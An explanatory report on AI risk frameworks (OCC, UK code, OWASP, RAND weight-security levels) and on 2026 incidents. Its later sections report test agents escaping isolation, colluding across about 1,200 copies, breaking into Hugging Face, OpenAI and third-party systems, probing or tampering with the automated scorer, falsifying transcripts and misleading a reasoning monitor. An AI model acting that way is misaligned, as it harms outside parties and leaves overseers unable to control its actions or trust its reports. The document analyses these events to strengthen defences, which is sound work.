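The government wrote the code with an international standard in mind and took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation that works mainly on telecommunications. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and a technical report on how to implement it. In January 2026 it announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles.

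That last step changed the document's status more than its contents. ETSI's own members approve a technical specification, while national standards bodies vote on a European Standard and then adopt it nationally. This makes it easier for buyers across Europe to ask for the same requirements to be met, but a hospital does not have to comply unless a law or contract refers to the standard.

### How bank examiners classify a use

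US bank examiners already inspect how banks manage their models. In April 2026, the OCC updated the model risk guidance they use, but left out generative and agentic AI because both were new and changing rapidly. On 4 November, it published a separate framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which is most relevant to those two kinds of system.

The OCC applies the term "super intelligence" (SI) to everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A bank's SI can therefore include systems that are not especially intelligent. One of the OCC's examples is a simple agent that follows fixed rules.

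The framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier can depend on what a failure could lead to, how much agency the bank gives the system, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication does not determine the tier, and the OCC points out that a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

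A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists the factors in more detail. They are the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers and finances, the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy and permissions, how well people can explain the results, where the system came from, and what else depends on it.

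### One model, three uses

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 complaints a day about card payments, many from people a shop has charged twice. It could use the same language model to handle them in three ways. The last row of the table uses simple ratings of low, medium and high to illustrate the reasoning.

| | Summarise complaints for staff | Draft replies and suggest refunds | Pay refunds of up to $200 |
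|---|---|---|---|
| What a failure could do | Waste an employee's time | Give a customer the wrong answer | Send money to a fraudster |
| Can the bank undo it? | Easily | Usually | Often not, once the customer has withdrawn the money |
| What the model may do | Read complaints | Read complaints and accounts | Read complaints and accounts, and start payments |
| Human oversight | An employee reads the original too | An employee approves each reply | A team watches and can stop the system |
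| Level | Low | Medium | High |

For the summaries, the bank might need little more than a named owner, an entry in its inventory and an occasional check of the results. The second use calls for a person "in the loop", who approves each output before anyone acts on it. That only works if the person has time. Reviewing 1,000 replies at three minutes each takes 50 hours, a day's work for about seven people. Two people would have less than a minute for each reply, and the bank would have much less oversight than its paperwork suggested.

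In the third use, people are "on the loop", meaning they monitor the system and can intervene. The higher level brings stronger controls. Before launch, the bank would write down what the agent may do, which systems it can reach, who can call on it, and when it must stop or hand over to a person. The bank would have someone outside the development team test the agent, and would rehearse switching it off and handling complaints without it.

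The limits on the agent's permissions probably help the most. Without a daily limit, an attacker who found a wording that always worked could in principle obtain 1,000 refunds of $200, or $200,000, in one day. If the bank capped the daily total at $10,000, the agent would stop after 50 such refunds. That cuts the worst day's loss by 95%, and the bank can work this out without estimating how likely the attack is. However, 50 fraudulent refunds early in the day would use up the cap and leave honest customers waiting for a human.

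The monitoring also has to change, because an average error rate is a good way to judge the summaries but can hide a rare and expensive failure. If the refund agent is right 99.9% of the time, it makes about one mistake a day, and the bank needs to know whether that mistake cost $5 or is the first sign of an attack. Morrison Foerster's summary covers both kinds of monitoring.

The framework does not require any of these controls. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it and did not intend it to create enforceable standards. Existing law still applies, and the OCC expects banks to operate safely. Morrison Foerster observes that the framework nonetheless shows banks what examiners may consider, which gives compliance officers a reason to read it before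 an examination.

In September, the umbrella group for state regulators did something similar, publishing questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so more banks may be examined under these tiers than under the OCC's.

The OCC words its framework cautiously, saying that controls "could" increase with the consequences and that classification "may" depend on the factors above. This lets an examiner treat a small local bank differently from a national one, but two examiners could also put the same refund agent on different levels. The OCC plans to revise the framework regularly, and it could measure how much examiners disagree by giving a dozen of them the same ten uses to classify.

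### Ranking by use and ranking by asset

A list of assets would barely distinguish the bank's three uses. The model and the complaints are the same in all three, and the customers' accounts are worth the same whether the model can only read them or can also pay out money. If the bank gave the model permission to make refunds, a ranking by use would immediately reflect the change, but the asset values in Breier and colleagues' method would stay the same unless somebody thought to list that permission as an asset.

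Ranking systems by use can miss risks that come from components they share. Suppose the bank also has a tool that summarises internal meetings. The bank rates the tool as low risk, because a bad summary does little damage, and gives it little protection. But the tool runs on the same server as the refund agent, and an attacker who takes over the tool can change the agent's instructions. An asset list that included the server would have drawn attention to this risk.

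The OCC's factors include permissions and connections between systems, so a careful examiner might catch this. Dependence on a shared supplier is harder to catch. Ten uses might each deserve a low rating but all depend on one company's model, so a single failure at that company would stop all ten at once. The OCC suggests the framework may help trace how risk spreads through a bank, but it does not require banks to add up their AI risk.

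A bank could combine the two rankings with a simple rule:

level of an asset = the higher of its own value and the highest level of any use that depends on it

Under this rule, a server worth almost nothing in itself is rated high because the refund agent depends on it. The bank would then have to check what else can change the server, and would find the meeting tool. To apply the rule, the bank needs both a list of uses, as in the OCC's framework, and an inventory with dependencies, as in the UK code. But a bank with many connected systems could end up rating almost everything high.

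### What the OWASP crosswalk can show

An organisation that follows several of these documents will meet many of the same controls under different names. A crosswalk is a table that matches them up. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU's AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. That makes 1,275 possible pairs, far more than a hospital could sensibly work through by itself.

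The numbers show how widely OWASP looked, but they do not measure how far the control lists overlap. To measure that, somebody would have to count how many vulnerabilities each pair of frameworks covers in common, and then check whether the controls ask for the same thing. The archive of old replies shows why the second step matters:

| | What goes on the list | What to do about tampering | Who has to do it |
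|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Components of the system | Detect unauthorised changes to named information | US federal agencies |
| UK code | Assets and their dependencies | Control versions, check new data and be able to restore a good copy | Organisations that choose to follow the code |
| OCC framework | Uses, with the data and actions allowed for each | Consider controls on the integrity of data and models | Nobody; examiners may ask about it |

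All three would count as covering the problem, and one test of the hospital's hash check could serve as evidence under each, which would save staff some work. But a hospital could meet the NIST control without having a clean copy to restore, or keep excellent copies without noticing that it needed them.

A match can also be much weaker than it looks. NIST's catalogue has a control on input validation, which looks like a natural match for prompt injection. Programmers have long used input validation to check that a date field contains a date, or that a name is not 4,000 characters long. A referral letter with a hidden instruction in ordinary English would pass every such check, so the hospital could record the control as implemented and be no safer from prompt injection than before.

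The frameworks in the crosswalk also differ in kind. A link to ATLAS may help an engineer understand how an attack works, whereas a link to the AI Act may point to a requirement that a company can be fined for ignoring. If the hospital counted both as "covered", it would lose that distinction.

OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find gaps in coverage, which is probably its best use. An empty cell is fairly informative because it means the people who made the table found no control in that framework for a known problem, while a full cell only helps the hospital find which control to read next.

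## Model weights as the asset to protect: RAND's security levels

Model weights may be the most important asset of a company that builds the most advanced AI models, whereas a bank or hospital has to compare many different assets. The weights hold the results of the company's spending on data, computing and research, in files that a thief could copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a framework for protecting those files from theft.

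### Why weights might come first

Training a leading model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. A thief who had GPT-4's weights could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the amount it cost to train the model. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

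According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of a model's safeguards are also part of its weights, so someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards and distribute the model.

A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot delete stolen weights from other people's computers, so the loss is permanent. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, citing cases at Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. These findings can both be true because Meta and Mistral had given copies to outsiders before the leaks.

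RAND also chose weights because they are easier to guard than other valuable parts of an AI system. Weights can take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data, and most employees can do their jobs without being able to copy them. A model's architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it, and training data is harder to guard because much of it comes from public sources that the company does not control.

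Weights are most exposed when a model is in use. According to *CloakLM* (2026), training tends to take place on purpose-built, tightly controlled computers, while everyday use spreads the weights across rented chips and shared data centres. If a developer let the hospital run a closed model on its own servers, the hospital would be storing weights that foreign spies might want.

### Interviews and attack routes

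RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were security or other senior staff at leading AI companies, and the rest included government security officials and specialists in insider threats. The researchers also searched academic papers, security reports and news coverage for real attacks.

RAND's report lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. It includes a route only if there was evidence that it had worked somewhere, several experts had confirmed it privately, or most of those who commented agreed that it was likely to emerge.

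| Category | Routes | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Getting hold of a login |
| Access control | 4 | Breaking the system that checks logins |
| Bypassing security | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting AI software or copying a model through its answers |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on equipment |
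| Physical access | 7 | Getting into a building or a device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruiting or pressuring staff |

RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so Breier and colleagues' additive scores would be a poor fit for this problem.

The experts then rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Each score roughly represents the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, so nobody can recalculate them from the individual answers.

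The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, which are the main reason to build the most expensive defences. Public evidence is little help, because many of the national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND defines a security level (SL) for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it.

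| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Commercial security products, multi-factor login, access limited to what each job requires |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
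| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

A simple rule gives the starting point for placing controls:

level of a control = the lowest class of attacker for which the attack it counters scores above 1

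RAND then adjusted the results with the experts, partly because controls affect one another. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one class of state attacker. A company that worried only about criminals could leave out the controls against those eight routes.

Each security level adds protections because a stronger attacker can defeat something the previous level relied on. Encryption and logins help against strangers, but an insider may already have the keys, so SL3 adds a second person's approval and software that prevents copying. A state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so SL4 moves the most important checks into hardware. A state might also have tampered with equipment before delivery, so at SL5 the company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source.

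The extra layers are there in case some controls fail. If an attacker had an even chance of defeating each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in four, and eight layers one in 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker who recruits that administrator can get past them all.

The experts had a heated debate about limits on how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a chatbot service sends out four megabytes of text a second. An attacker who took over the whole connection would need nearly six days to copy out the weights, and one who hid them in 1% of the traffic would need about 19 months. But if the same system also sent out four gigabytes of video a second, an attacker using the whole connection would need just over eight minutes. The limit is much more useful for a text service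 than for a video service.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design that uses proven technologies a developer could install today. But the design is only for running models, and its limited connections and fixed software would suit an emergency service better than a popular chatbot. In an essay for the think tank IFP, researchers who worked on the 2024 report have since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

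A developer can use the levels to decide which group of controls to install first, but not which control to install first within a group. The experts agreed more on what belonged at each level than on which measures contributed most to security. RAND leaves others to decide which level a model needs. It has not tested a company at each level against the attackers that level is meant to stop, so the claim that SL3 would probably stop a crime syndicate rests on expert judgement.

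### What developers promise and what outsiders found

Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One developer promised to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in certain dangerous areas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave that developer 0% for quantitative security thresholds because it had set none. RAND also expects some of the higher-level measures to take years, so a developer that waits for such evidence could have a dangerous model long before it can secure the weights.

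Anthropic uses its own scale and calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, says ASL-3 covers attacks by criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. ASL-3 does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, or by governments that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes no leading developer can currently stop those attackers.

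Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs can run. RAND introduces measures like these at SL3 and SL4, but a company reaches a level only when it has all of that level's measures. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. That is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

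On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on outside assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

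The objection matters because an outsider can hardly tell whether a second person checks each request for access. Even by Anthropic's own account, the company probably falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3, because SL3 covers insiders and ASL-3 excludes the sophisticated ones.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it. She was one of the experts RAND consulted for the 2024 report, so her endorsement of its standard is not entirely independent.

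In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, as Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, and RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a threat to model weights than the headlines suggested, especially as breaking into a company is much easier than removing terabytes of weights. But it does suggest that small teams with AI tools can now attempt attacks that once required a larger organisation. If so, RAND's 2024 scores are too low for its weaker classes of attacker, and some SL4 controls may belong at SL3.

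Both companies are trying to improve. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers have been recruiting from the intelligence agencies, which would help with SL4's requirement for staff who have dealt with state attackers. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap also warns that security depends on its weakest link, so the unfinished improvements could matter more than the completed ones.

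In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security in that project, but later added the physical security of data centres to its goals.

### Do weights deserve first place?

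Guarding weights achieves less if attackers can download something nearly as good. RAND accepts this and excludes models that their developers have already released. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are narrowing the gap with American ones. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks and found that they trailed the leading models but were often capable enough to be worrying. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, freely available models might already be able to do much of the same.

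The best reply is that the value of secrecy depends on how far a protected model is ahead of free ones. If free models catch up in nine months, stopping a theft today protects nine months of advantage, which could still matter a great deal if defenders need that time to repair hospitals and power grids. SL4 and SL5 take years to build, so the case for them depends mainly on how dangerous future models will be and how far they will stay ahead of free ones.

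A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes a model trained on them noticeably better at high-risk tasks. To make such copying harder, Anthropic shows users summaries of its model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text between the steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, they improved clearly less at coding and hacking, though results in biology were mixed.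 Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

RAND's catalogue already includes distillation, and SL3 limits the number of queries from one account. Making a model harder to copy through its answers also makes stealing the weights more attractive, so a developer that improved only its defences against distillation could make a break-in more likely.

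An intruder may not need a copy of the weights to use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks with no filters to block dangerous biology requests, but nobody took any weights. The incident supports both sides of the argument. The contractors could use one of the company's strongest models without breaking into where the weights were stored, but Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had stolen the weights.

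There is a stronger case for giving training methods the same protection as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Drawing on 20 experts, it identifies 44 attack routes and defines another five security levels. It cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, and with computing prices unchanged, a training run that cost $300 million would cost $75 million after 16 months. A rival 16 months behind could save most of the $300 million by stealing the newer methods.

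A thief who steals weights has one working model immediately, while stolen methods could improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But the methods are useful only to an organisation with enough computers, data and skilled engineers, or to someone who can sell them to one. They also lose their value once other researchers discover them independently.

Methods are much harder to contain than weights, because an employee can give away an important one in a casual conversation, which no limit on outgoing data will stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing knowledge among teams so that fewer people know a complete method, although researchers who cannot discuss their work may repeat each other's mistakes. Their security levels for methods build on those for weights, partly because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods behind them. But a company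 can choose a higher level for one asset than for the other.

Customers might rank the assets differently again. If the hospital sent patients' messages to an outside model, it would lose little from a theft of the weights but a great deal from a theft of the messages. Many of RAND's controls, such as secure logins and guarded data centres, would protect both. The transfer limits designed for terabytes of weights would not protect the messages, because each message is only a few hundred bytes long.

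Evaluation material also needs protection. A model may pass a safety test because the questions leaked into its training data. The developer can write new tests, but only if it notices the leak. A team focused on weights could also overlook the settings that control safeguards. For nearly a year, one setting at Anthropic switched off the biology filters for about 50,000 outside contractors, along with the records of what those filters would have caught. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented this failure. A later review of saved transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

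RAND's 2024 framework covers only theft, so a developer also needs controls against anyone who changes its weights or interferes with training. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The company aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for insider threats. It now counts its own models as insiders.

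## The agent break-ins of July 2026: when the model is the intruder

OpenAI also had reason to count its models as insiders. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models and datasets. They also broke into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

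### Why the agents did it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target system. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out how much its models could do. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

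Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune reported that they were looking for test answers in the company's datasets, and OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary cause. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this.

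If METR is right, a team that guarded only the test answers would have guarded the wrong thing.

METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their investigation also did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI itself, so the facts about it come only from OpenAI.

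### What the agents affected

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an outsider's account on a storage platform and broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Inside OpenAI, agents caused an outage through heavy use of a service that supplies software packages to test environments, then gained administrator access to it. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over part of a running test that other agents were connecting to. OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to tamper with the software that scored their tests. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

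The table sorts these things into assets and shows which of the published lists would have prompted a team to write each one down.

| What the agents affected | Lists that would have named it |
|---|---|
| Another company's servers, data and code | None directly; ENISA's includes suppliers |
| OpenAI's stored secrets | Tidjon and Khomh's (passwords and keys) |
| The software-package service | Tidjon and Khomh's (applications and servers) |
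| The running test | Tidjon and Khomh's (virtual machines and servers) |
| The automated scorer, which agents tried to tamper with | Intel's (validation criteria), if the team reads the entry broadly; Tidjon and Khomh's (applications) |
| Records of what the agents did | Intel's (outputs) |

The last row is there because agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if graders and monitors use a separate record. A company that depends on transcripts to investigate its agents should still list them as an asset and keep a copy where the agents can't reach it.

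A team using both Tidjon and Khomh's list and Intel's would therefore have named almost everything that OpenAI itself lost control of. The package service would still have seemed unimportant, because most people would not assign a high value to a tool for installing software. An inventory that recorded dependencies, as the UK code requires, would have shown that many supposedly separate tests relied on it.

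Hugging Face's servers are harder to place in an asset inventory. ENISA and ANSSI both let an organisation list outside companies that it depends on, so OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, could have listed Hugging Face. But that entry would have covered only what OpenAI stood to lose if Hugging Face failed, and would have left out what Hugging Face stood to lose from OpenAI's tests.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its internal systems. OpenAI was monitoring its own assets, and it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face because they had also targeted OpenAI's systems.

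### Four intrusions at other people's expense

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into third parties' systems during security tests built by an outside firm. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

| Model | What it affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, where it published a malicious package; 15 systems that installed the package; a security company's database |
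| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with a name like the fictional target's; the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Unrelated outsiders' accounts; the model stopped once it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outsiders' systems, which it broke into after it could not abort its task |

All four intrusions hit other people's systems, so a team that checked only Anthropic's own data and models could easily have found nothing wrong. Anthropic found the fourth case late. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some from tests with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

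In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the target was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

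Which control a company should pay for depends on what caused the incidents. Fixing a bad network setting removes the risk only if that setting was the whole cause. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions. Isolation does not help when the job requires a connection, as many ordinary uses of agents do.

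Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident to measure how often its models behave this way. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. These figures are useful because few of the frameworks offer measured rates for the likelihood column, though Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

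A third company, Meta, has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Safety and security

Asset lists normally include a model as something to protect. RAND's security levels, for example, are meant to prevent theft of the weights. After the July break-in, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, the sort of control RAND recommends, but did so to protect others from the model.

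Heidy Khlaaf's 2023 report for the security firm Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security from safety. Security means preventing people or conditions in a system's surroundings, often hostile ones, from harming the system, while safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, including people, the natural environment and property. If someone steals the hospital's patient records, that is a security failure, but if the assistant recommends a fatal dose when nobody has tampered with it, it is a safety failure.

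Khlaaf argues that threat modelling is poorly suited to harms that a system causes, because it is designed to protect the system from outside threats. She would start from hazards, which are conditions in which a system could damage health, life, assets or the environment. A threat can be one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. By this reasoning, a company would first ask what harm its agents could do, then include attackers among the possible causes.

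She borrows a tool for this from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather. For ExploitGym, the conditions might have been that each agent works alone, cannot reach the internet, and has a task with a solution. An assessor would then ask what the agents might do if any of these stopped being true.

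The condition about solutions was doubtful from the start, since 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model. Anthropic admits a similar gap in its testing, which had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. The right three conditions are much easier to pick after the incident than before it.

Khlaaf's own method lists computing power, data, tooling, parts of the AI system, staff, money and physical property as assets. The package service and the automated scorer fit under tooling or parts of the system. Hugging Face's servers do not fit, because she asks an organisation to account for "its assets". Her definition of a hazard does cover them, because it does not depend on who owns the property.

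She also rejects failure mode and effects analysis for AI, the technique that Mauri and Damiani use, because engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random. The July incident supports her, because no part wore out and the research model persisted, as OpenAI had trained it to do. Yet a team could have identified the danger if it had applied one of Mauri and Damiani's prompts, "What must the asset not do?", to the model.

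### Widening the list

A supporter of asset lists can reply that this requires no new method. The team can add other people's systems to the list and enter the model twice, as an asset and as a threat. ISO's guidance already allows for technical sources of risk, and MATRA scores accidents in which an agent damages a database without any attacker.

Intel's method would need little change to treat an agent as the attacker. The team would record what the agent could do to each asset, starting with the tools that the test provides. However, the advice to analyse attackers with different access separately would need to change. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate pooled what they found, so separate analyses would have understated the danger. A team should assume that copies of a model can combine their access unless it has good evidence otherwise.

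The widened list would probably have helped, but one of its two weaknesses is that it has no natural end. An agent on the open internet can reach millions of systems, and nobody at OpenAI could have listed them all or known which ones the agents would choose. A single entry for "everything outside the test" is more practical. It doesn't identify what an intrusion would damage, but it directs the team's attention to the boundary, where they can act.

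The other weakness is in how the assets are valued. The organisation that lists the assets also rates them and accepts the residual risk, but here outsiders bear part of the loss. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a break-in that would cost the developer $1 million and outsiders $9 million. Better isolation would remove the risk for $50,000.

expected loss to the developer = 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000

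expected loss to everyone = 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

A developer that counts only its own losses would reject the isolation, even though it saves twice what it costs when other people's losses are included. Adding a row for other people's systems changes this only if the developer values those systems realistically, and their owners have no say in the valuation. Hugging Face, for example, had no chance to accept or refuse the risk of OpenAI's test.

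### What the October guidance asks developers to prepare

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), named this kind of event an "SI control incident". They define it as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set. It counts whether or not it affects an outsider. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the agencies do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of these incidents.

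A footnote makes nearly the same distinction as Khlaaf. A system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The July break-in was both, a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. It could be an agent making an unauthorised payment.

The October definition of a control incident would have applied well before July. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Both look like control incidents, even though no outsider had yet reported any harm. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable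 or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, so that companies have a reason to record smaller warnings.

The guidance groups its ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It treats inventories of assets and risks as established good practice and adds measures for agents. Several correspond closely to what went wrong:

| What developers should prepare | What happened in 2026 |
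|---|---|
| Limits on communication between agents | About 1,200 agents shared their findings |
| Instructions that state the scope of a task | None of Anthropic's four prompts said which systems were in scope |
| Criteria for how serious an incident is | OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert |
| A quick way to stop agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests more than five hours after the alert of 19 July |
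| A channel for reports from outsiders | OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same attack separately for days |

Developers should also restrict agents' access to what each task needs, hold drills, and design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The agencies want them to test their monitors too, which is good advice because monitors can fail in unexpected ways. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

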